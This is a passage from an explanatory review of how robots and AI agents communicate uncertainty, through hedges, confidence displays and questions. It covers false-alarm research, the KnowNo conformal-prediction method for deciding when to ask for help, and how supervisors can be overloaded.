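The model's own hedges worked much worse, although their wording was the same. Of the 42 moves the model hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all the moves in the study were wrong. The model's elicited belief had an AUROC of 0.50 on these puzzles, so this part of the experiment tested hedges that were little better than random.

People believed the hedges anyway. Acceptance of hedged moves dropped from 87% in the description group to 49% when the move was right, and from 57% to 41% when it was wrong. For wrong moves without a hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. Supervisors who learn to rely on hedges may likewise check unhedged actions less carefully.

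The gap between right and wrong moves was 10 points with these hedges and 22 points with the description alone. This suggests that the hedges did harm, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14). The fall from 87% to 49% comes from only 13 moves, which the researchers did not test separately. The evidence that targeting matters is much stronger, because oracle hedges, which used the same words but only on wrong moves, gave a gap 27 points larger.

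Poorly targeted hedges waste more time when the robot is usually right. Compared with the description alone, the model's own hedges made people accept about 18 percentage points fewer right moves but only 7 points fewer wrong ones. Suppose a supervisor reacted to a robot arm in the same way, and that, as before, a check takes one minute and a wrong box wastes five. The hedges would then save time only if more than about 40% of the fetches were wrong. The arm in the earlier examples gets 30 of 100 fetches wrong, so its supervisor would lose less time with descriptions alone.

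Participants judged recorded turns, so their choices did not affect the puzzle. Undoing a right move had no consequences for them, and they never saw the Worker respond. A supervisor whose needless checks delay real orders would have a reason to make fewer of them, and she would also see whether each fetch the robot hedged about was right.

### Twelve errors in 48 warnings

A hypothetical robot arm gets 20 of 100 fetches wrong. It hedges on 60% of the wrong fetches but also on 45% of the right ones, close to the rates Poelitz and colleagues found for the entropy rule.

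| | Fetches | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Not hedged | 52 | 8 | 15% |

A hedged fetch is more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, but the hedges don't carry much information. If checks and wrong boxes take up the same time as before, the supervisor loses 100 minutes whether she checks every fetch or none, and 88 minutes if she checks only the hedged ones. If a wrong box wasted less than four minutes, she would do best to ignore the hedges.

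Over a shift, she would find nothing wrong in three out of four checks. She would also have trouble noticing that the hedges meant anything, because chance alone could easily produce a difference between 25% and 15% in 100 fetches. She would need the results of about 270 fetches before a difference that size passed the usual statistical test.

If an arm says "I'm not sure" and has fetched the right box, the hedge isn't strictly a false alarm, because it means only that something may be wrong, not that something is. It is accurate on fetches with a 25% chance of error. But the supervisor has still left another job to look at a box that was fine, so research on false alarms probably gives a reasonable idea of how she will react.

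Many alarms in use are less reliable than this arm. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites research in which 85 to 99.4% of hospital alarms were invalid, and intensive-care nurses faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day. Computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and considered 83% of them false. In hospitals, false alarms slow the response to real emergencies, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

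Designers usually try to miss as few dangerous events as possible, so they set the alarm to go off at the slightest deviation from normal and accept the many false alarms that result (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*). A robot maker worried about accidents could easily do the same by making its robots hedge at the slightest doubt.

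False alarms can also affect what people do when the alarm is silent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. For some students, a synthetic voice announced when the gauge left its safe range. Each student had 80 trials, half of which included a real failure.

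| Alarm | Real failures announced | False alarms | Detection of failures (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm gave false warnings but never missed a failure detected failures less well than students with no alarm. They still took some notice of it, agreeing with 93% of its true warnings and 35% of its false ones. They were also worse at the joystick task than students with a perfect alarm, even when their own alarm was silent. This was apparently because they were watching the gauge themselves, although silence always meant there was no failure. An arm that hedges too often could likewise draw a supervisor's attention away from her other robots, even while it is silent.

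This result may not apply to every job. The students had to read a difficult gauge to check each alarm, and each group had only eight people. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes mixed results from driving simulators. Many studies found that false alarms made drivers respond less to warnings, but others found similar responses at different rates of false alarms. One found a benefit, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. The consequences of false alarms and missed hazards also differ between jobs. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that a train that brakes unnecessarily may only be late, while one that fails to detect a person may kill them.

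People can also follow a poor signal for too long. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort products by the length of a bar, with advice from a system that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. They made the task hard enough that the students' own accuracy should fall between the two. Feedback after each decision helped students make better use of the good system, but it did not stop them from following the poor one when they should have relied on themselves. A supervisor may therefore not learn to ignore bad hedges even if she sees the results.

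### Learning what the robot's confidence means

People learn much faster when a system's stated confidence separates right actions from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI system's judgement of which colour had more dots and its confidence as a percentage. Participants decided whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task.

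| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, most people learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. People had much more trouble when the AI's confidence was reversed. In that group, 44% were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

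Li and Steyvers described the learning with an equation:

ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence, and *v* is how likely a person thinks the AI is to be right, given that confidence. *b* is her general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly she responds to changes in its confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to how surprising the result was. If she becomes warier of the AI in general, *b* falls. Using the stated confidence to decide when to trust the AI requires a high *w*.

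With the overconfident AI, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average, and *w* rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. A person with these values would at first take a stated 60% to mean about a 70% chance of being right, but by the end only about 32%. She would take a stated 80% to mean about 80% at first and 88% by the end. She would thus become more suspicious of moderate confidence and more trusting of high confidence, which is much more useful than distrusting everything.

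This suggests that a supervisor could work well with an arm that announces 99% on its good fetches and 80% on its doubtful ones. But the experiment made learning unusually easy. Someone who used the confidence perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, whereas the puzzle models' entropy had AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.66 for detecting errors. A supervisor can't make up for information missing from a signal by learning what the signal means. She may also not find out that a box was wrong until a customer complains hours later. Li and Steyvers expect delayed feedback to make learning harder, and they tested only a single session.

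*How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022), a master's thesis, tested confidence statements in a task closer to a supervisor's work. In the study, 66 volunteers guided a simulated robot through a wrecked building and decided what medical help to send to the victims it found. A trained experimenter secretly played the robot. The robot recommended the right help 70% of the time, and participants knew this from the start. On one of two missions, it also stated its confidence in each recommendation.

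The stated confidence averaged 70%, but the researchers assigned it to victims at random, so it could not help participants tell which recommendations were wrong. Participants followed about 72% of recommendations with a stated confidence and 70% without one. Their trust was slightly but not significantly higher with it (*p* = 0.121), although the thesis's abstract reports higher trust as a finding.

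Wolff found that participants followed the robot's advice about as often as it was right, but this does not show that they relied on it appropriately, as Wolff concludes. If 70 of 100 recommendations were right, a participant who recognised every error would follow only those 70. Another who followed 70 at random would accept about 21 wrong ones and reject about 21 right ones. Both would have a reliance score of 0.70. To measure whether people are selective, researchers have to record which recommendations people follow, as Poelitz and colleagues did.

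### Knowing who would do better

Even a well-placed hedge helps only if the supervisor can judge that action better than the robot. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rightly accepted more advice when a system's confidence was high, but made no better decisions overall. They had trouble with the same cases as the system, so when they rejected its doubtful advice, they had only their own unreliable judgement to fall back on. A supervisor looking through a robot arm's camera has the same problem when the arm can't tell blue from grey in poor light. She would need to walk over or turn on a lamp to see better.

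In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) studied decision-support software and found that showing people the system's uncertainty did not improve their joint performance compared with showing only its recommendations. When the researchers also explained what people and the system were each good at, participants more often relied on their own judgement when it was right to do so, and overall performance improved somewhat. Similarly, a robot arm's training manual could tell the supervisor that she is better at recognising faded labels and the arm is better at judging weight. She would then have a reason to step in when the robot hedges about a label, but not when it hedges about weight.

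The supervisor may also need to know the robot's second choice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people matched customers' emails to prepared replies that an AI system had ranked, and saw its confidence as either numbers or traffic lights. For two of the ten emails, the right reply was ranked second. In one of these, the top two replies scored 0.50 (a yellow light) and 0.24 (a red light). The red light may have steered people away from the right reply, since 43 of 51 people with lights chose that reply, compared with 51 of 53 with numbers. In the other, the top two scored 0.57 and 0.43, both shown as yellow, and people with lights did better (45 of 51 against 35 of 53). Two emails are too few to establish which format is better, but they illustrate how a warning about the first choice can fail if the display also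 discourages people from taking the second.

### Trust after a failure

Stating doubt can also affect how people react after a robot fails. In the study by Kox and colleagues, 64 civilians and 65 soldiers watched videos of two searches of abandoned buildings, each with a different drone flying ahead. One drone gave a percentage with its advice and the other did not. Halfway through each search, the drone wrongly reported that the way was clear, and the searcher ran into a thief or a smoking bomb that did not explode. The drone that gave percentages had made this report "with 70% certainty".

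Before the mistake, civilians trusted the two drones almost equally. Afterwards, their average trust in both fell from 4.45 to 2.73 on a six-point scale, but they trusted the drone that had stated its certainty more than the other, by 0.43 points. At the end of the search, the gap was still 0.35 points. Soldiers also trusted that drone slightly more overall, but the researchers found no clear sign that its percentage softened the effect of the mistake (*p* = 0.092).

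The civilians' reaction was reasonable. If a drone reports that it is 70% certain, people should expect it to be wrong about three times in ten, so one mistake is weak evidence against it. Reporting a clear path without qualification is a stronger claim, and the thief's presence shows that it was wrong. Kox and colleagues also cite research in which a robot's mishap did less damage to people's opinion of it when they had been warned that the task was difficult for the robot.

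However, a drone could get the same protection by saying "70%" before every report, even if the figure meant nothing. The participants only watched videos and rated their trust, so the study doesn't show whether those who heard the percentage would have entered the next room more carefully.

The researchers also tested an apology after the mistake, in which the drone blamed a faulty camera signal and said it was sorry. Civilians' trust recovered by 0.80 points with the apology, compared with 0.34 without it. The apology made no significant difference to soldiers' trust. Some of them explained that soldiers readily say "I was wrong" but seldom "I am sorry".

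## Stating doubt or asking for help

A robot arm that is unsure which box to fetch can say "I think it's this one" or ask "Do you mean this one or the one beside it?" Both can come from the same estimate, but if nobody responds, the robot fetches the box after the hedge and waits after the question. The hedge leaves the supervisor to decide whether to respond and how, while the question needs an answer and makes clear what kind of answer would help.

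### When nobody can answer

Suppose the supervisor is busy with another robot when the arm reaches for a box that has a 60% chance of being wrong. As before, a wrong box wastes five minutes, so a hedge that she misses wastes three minutes on average. If the arm instead asks a question that she needs a minute to answer, this takes that minute plus however long the arm waits for her to get to it. Asking is therefore better only if she gets to the question within two minutes. If the chance of error is 30%, the limit is 30 seconds. These limits are too strict if the arm can fetch something else while it waits.

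If the supervisor has gone home, a hedge is useless and a question can hold up the work until morning. A robot arm then needs a rule for what to do without an answer, such as leaving a box on the shelf and going on to the next order.

A question can also do harm when the supervisor knows no more than the robot. The arm gives its two most likely boxes probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25. If the supervisor knows which box she wants, asking her to choose between those two raises the chance of success from 70% to 95%. If she is looking at the same dim camera image and picks one at random, the chance falls to about 48%. She would do better to tell the arm to follow its own first choice, but then the question would only have delayed the task.

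### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Much of the recent work on robots that ask questions builds on a method called KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed for robots that use a language model to plan. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), describes an earlier planner, SayCan, that combined a language model's scores with learned estimates of what the robot could do in its surroundings. KnowNo added a statistical rule for when to ask for help. It works like this:

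1. The language model receives a written description of the scene, the instruction and some examples from other scenes. It proposes four different next actions, labelled A to D.
2. The software adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here".
3. The model chooses among the five letters, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that action's score. Scoring single letters stops the length of a description from affecting the result.
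4. The robot keeps every action whose score reaches a cut-off.
5. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose between them. The person stops the robot if none of them is right.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to decide how many answers to keep. Ren and colleagues collected 400 cases, marked the right action in each and recorded the score that the model had given it. They then ranked these scores from highest to lowest. The cut-off is the score in position *k*:

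*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up

Here *N* is the number of past cases and *ε* is the failure rate that the user will accept. With 400 cases and a failure rate of 15%, *k* is 341. If the right action in position 341 scored 0.20, the cut-off is 0.20, and the right action would have passed in at least 341 of the 400 cases. In practice, the researchers allowed for an unlucky choice of past cases by setting the cut-off slightly lower, so that more actions passed.

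With a cut-off of 0.20, the boxes at 0.70 and 0.25 pass and the one at 0.05 does not, so the arm asks which of the first two the supervisor means. If the two less likely boxes scored 0.15 each, only the first box would pass, and the arm would fetch it without asking, although the chance of error would still be 30%. The method controls the failure rate over many fetches but does not guarantee the result of any particular one.

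For a task with several steps, KnowNo records the lowest score among the correct steps and ranks whole tasks by it, so one cut-off covers the entire task.

### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues prove that a robot using this method, with a person's help, will complete at least the chosen share of new tasks. The proof doesn't require the language model's scores to be accurate. If the scores are poor, the cut-off falls, more actions pass and the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B whatever they stood for. In a set of kitchen jobs, KnowNo still met its target of 85% correct plans with GPT-3.5, but it asked for help on 86% of the jobs, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM 2.

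The guarantee depends on four other conditions. New cases must come from the same mix as the past ones, so the guarantee no longer holds if someone calibrates the arm on well-lit shelves and then moves it to a dim bench. The person must always answer correctly. The written description must include the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out whatever action it chooses.

Tests on real robots show how much the last condition matters.

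| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food (target 75%) | Never asks | 41% | 38% | – |
| Sorting toy food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Kitchen jobs (target 85%) | Never asks | 62% | 51% | – |
| Kitchen jobs (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of jobs |

In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan often enough to meet the target but completed only 76% of the jobs. Asking which bowl a person means can help the robot choose a plan, but it doesn't prevent physical mistakes such as dropping the bowl.

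With KnowNo, the robot asked for help less often than with a simpler method that adds options to the list until their scores reach a fixed total. To plan equally well with the simpler method, the robot needed help on 72% of the sorting steps and 81% of the kitchen jobs. But with KnowNo it still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting tasks. That rate would suit a supervisor standing beside one robot much better than a supervisor overseeing six. The researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so ordinary work should produce fewer questions.

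### Fewer questions and different kinds of help

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) reduced the number of questions by taking the cut-off into account when training the language model. The training penalises the model when a wrong action passes the cut-off along with the right one. They tested a small model, Gemma 3 with a billion parameters, on missions in a simulated grid world, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. Before any training, the model asked for help at every step and so planned every mission correctly, which shows that a robot can meet such a guarantee without being useful.

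| Target for correct plans | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Correct plans with CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 99.0% |

Ordinary training on the missions accounted for most of the reduction. In the last two columns, raising the target from 85% to 96% produced 13 times as many questions but only two more correct plans per 100 missions. In a different grid with new objects, CoFineLLM asked at 6% of steps and planned 98.1% of missions correctly, although the guarantee doesn't cover such a change.

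Finding an object in a picture from a person's description is closer to fetching the blue box. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) compared methods on this task with a limited number of simulated confirmations. Two newer ways of applying conformal prediction were more accurate than KnowNo however many questions the robot could ask. One of them compared objects in the picture with each other, and its accuracy improved fastest when the robot could ask few questions. But it considered only the five most likely objects, which limited its accuracy when the robot could ask more.

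Other successors address cases where a robot has the right plan but may fail to carry it out. UPS, the system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), lets the robot say it can't do the job. The robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each. A language model then describes the results and compares them with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one result passes the cut-off, the robot goes ahead. If several pass, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to take the controls and correct its movement, then learns from the correction.

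On ambiguous instructions, UPS succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than a similar system that never asked. Training on the corrections added about another 15 points in the two tasks with a real robot. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so 15 points is a difference of three trials. Human input took up 5 to 6% of the robot's steps in three tasks, compared with 16 to 27% for a robot that asked for control whenever several copies of its model disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step, which probably understates the interruption to a supervisor who has to stop working to read it.

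*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) describes R2-VLA, the most recent of these systems. A trained predictor estimates how far the robot's next movement will differ from an expert's, and if the estimate is above a threshold, an expert supplies the movement. To choose the threshold, the researchers run complete tasks with many candidate values and count the failures. Suppose the user accepts a 10% failure rate and one threshold leads to two failures in 100 runs. If the true failure rate were 10%, two or fewer failures would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the threshold is safe. The test has to be stricter when there are many candidates, because one of them could pass by luck. Of the thresholds that pass, R2-VLA uses the one that leads to the fewest requests for help.

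In simulated household tasks, this raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 points, depending on the underlying model, and met the chosen target in most settings. The baseline robot got no help, so part of the gain comes from the expert's own skill.

### Asking only people who can help

All these systems assume that somebody present knows the answer. *Natural Communication about Uncertainties in Situated Interaction*, by Pejsa, Saw and colleagues, describes an office assistant from 2014 that took into account whether anybody did. The assistant, an animated head on a screen outside the office of its owner, Zack, greeted visitors, passed on messages and arranged meetings. For each thing it needed to know, the software stored the entropy of its estimate, which measured its doubt, and a list of other uncertain estimates that might be causing that doubt. It used the amount of doubt to decide whether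 to react and the cause to decide how.

In a demonstration, the assistant asked two visitors whether one of them was John, and one said yes. The assistant recognised the word but couldn't tell which visitor had spoken. It apologised, explained, "I can't tell who is speaking when you stand so close together", and asked which of them was John. As it spoke, it had a bewildered expression and looked from one to the other. The visitors moved apart, which removed the cause of the problem for the rest of the conversation.

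Later, the assistant told them, "I think Zack is running a little late." It was unsure about this too, but it hedged instead of asking because the visitors couldn't know where Zack was. It also looked up and away from them to show that it wasn't expecting an answer. It is sensible for a robot arm, too, to ask when its supervisor is likely to know the answer and otherwise to state its doubt. It should ask her which box she means if it can't tell, but if it isn't sure whether a sealed box is heavy, it may do better to say so and lift the box carefully.

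Pejsa and colleagues expected their system to be unsure far more often than a person would be, and thought mentioning every doubt would seem unnatural. While listening, the system made at most one facial expression for each problem. It gave priority to people already in the conversation and to basic problems, such as being unsure whether anyone was talking to it. The researchers wrote these rules by hand and did not test them on users.

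A delivery robot on a pavement may have only strangers nearby to ask for help. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) left a robot in front of a puddle full of leaves at three places on a university campus in Sydney, for 15.5 hours in total, and secretly controlled it. When it got "stuck", a pair of lenses like binoculars flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look in saw a picture of the puddle and a written request for help, and could answer aloud.

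Passers-by, alone or in groups, helped the robot 29 times, about once every half hour. Based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, roughly 13,000 people walked past, or about 450 for each time the robot got help. The researchers added a waving flag and later a two-note beep. The beep made more people look, but neither addition clearly increased the number who helped.

The researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine hadn't realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood it needed help but left it alone, most often because it was somebody else's property or they felt unqualified. People who stopped generally enjoyed the encounter, and most told the robot it was safe to go on.

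The low rate of help is partly a result of the design. Yu and colleagues deliberately hid the request because earlier research had found that people thought it impolite for a robot to ask aloud. Their study can't show how many people would have answered a spoken "Can I drive through this puddle?" The nine people who hadn't noticed the problem would have learned what was wrong from that question, and it might have reassured those who thought the job needed an expert. Even so, a company that relied on passers-by would have to accept long waits and decide how far to trust the answers, since strangers aren't responsible for the robot and KnowNo's guarantee assumes that every answer is right.

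### What answering does to the supervisor

Answering a question can make people less careful about what comes next. The evidence comes from a study of a chat assistant, not a robot. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that a fitter could install within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Language models had generated all the advice in advance, and the researchers had checked it. One piece of advice met every requirement, and the other two each broke one, for example by suggesting an installation that took two weeks.

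| Result | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the advice, on average | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct advice unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty advice unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The gap between the two acceptance rates was about the same without questions (22 points) as with them (24 points). Questions made people more willing to accept advice in general but no better at picking out the faulty advice. Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but did not report more trust in the assistant.

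Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the advice followed the preferences people had just stated. When the assistant asked no questions, the researchers chose between the options at random. More worryingly, people who answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty advice when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Preferences may also explain some of this difference, but people pointed out the fault less often when it was next to a question (23% against 37%), which suggests they had stopped checking that part.

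A supervisor who has just told the arm "the one on the left" may likewise assume the matter is settled and look away. The arm could still have misheard her, or taken "left" from its own point of view instead of hers. It could describe its choice before it grips so that she can catch a mistake, since precise descriptions helped people catch errors in the puzzle study described earlier.

### Software agents that stop to ask

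Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

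The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In some of those cases, the agent may have failed to ask a question it should have asked. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons, and cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The agent asked more questions on harder tasks, as one would expect if it had some sense of its own doubt, but this doesn't show that it asked at the steps where it would otherwise have gone wrong. In the puzzle study, for example, the models asked about far fewer instructions than they got wrong.

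### One supervisor and many questions

The six arms from an earlier example each make one fetch a minute and are unsure about 40% of them. If they hedge, they all keep moving, and the supervisor deals with as many hedges as she can. If they ask instead, each arm works for two and a half minutes on average between questions. She can answer one question a minute, so an arm gets an answer at most once every six minutes. It stands still for at least three and a half of those, and she has no time for anything else. If the arms asked about only 10% of their fetches, she could answer every question and have almost half her time left.

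The arms should therefore save their questions for the fetches where an answer is worth most. A fixed threshold, such as asking whenever confidence is below 80%, can't do this because it treats all mistakes alike. Rabanser and colleagues use a standard definition of risk from safety engineering, which multiplies the probability of a failure by its severity. By that definition, an arm should ask when

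(1 − *p*) × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that it is right, *h* is the harm if it is wrong and *c* is the cost of asking. The cost of asking includes the time that other robots spend waiting. The table measures everything in minutes and assumes that the supervisor always knows the answer.

| What the arm is fetching | Cost of a mistake | Ask below this confidence if a question costs 1 minute | Ask below this confidence if a question costs 3 minutes |
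|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaning rag | 1.5 minutes | 33% | Never ask |
| An ordinary box | 5 minutes | 80% | 40% |
| A bottle of solvent | 100 minutes | 99% | 97% |

An arm that asks whenever its confidence is below 80% would ask about a rag at 70% confidence, where mistakes waste 27 seconds on average. It would fetch the solvent without asking at 95% confidence, where mistakes waste five minutes on average. The last column shows that the arm should also ask less often when the supervisor is busy, though this should hardly change what it does with the solvent.

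KnowNo has the same weakness as a fixed threshold, because it counts all wrong actions equally. Ren and colleagues describe a robot that has to put a bowl in the microwave, where one of the bowls is metal and could start a fire. If the robot's scores for "this bowl is plastic" and "this bowl is metal" were 0.85 and 0.15, a cut-off of 0.20 would let it go ahead.

Weighing the harm works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. An arm that reports 99.5% when it is right 95% of the time would never ask about the solvent. KnowNo can work with poor scores because its cut-off comes from past results. A designer could combine the two by sorting tasks by how much harm a mistake would do, and giving each group its own past cases and its own target. With a target of 99.9%, for example, the dangerous group would need at least 999 past cases before the robot could ever act alone. With only 400,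 the formula gives position 401, which doesn't exist, so every action would pass and the robot would always ask.
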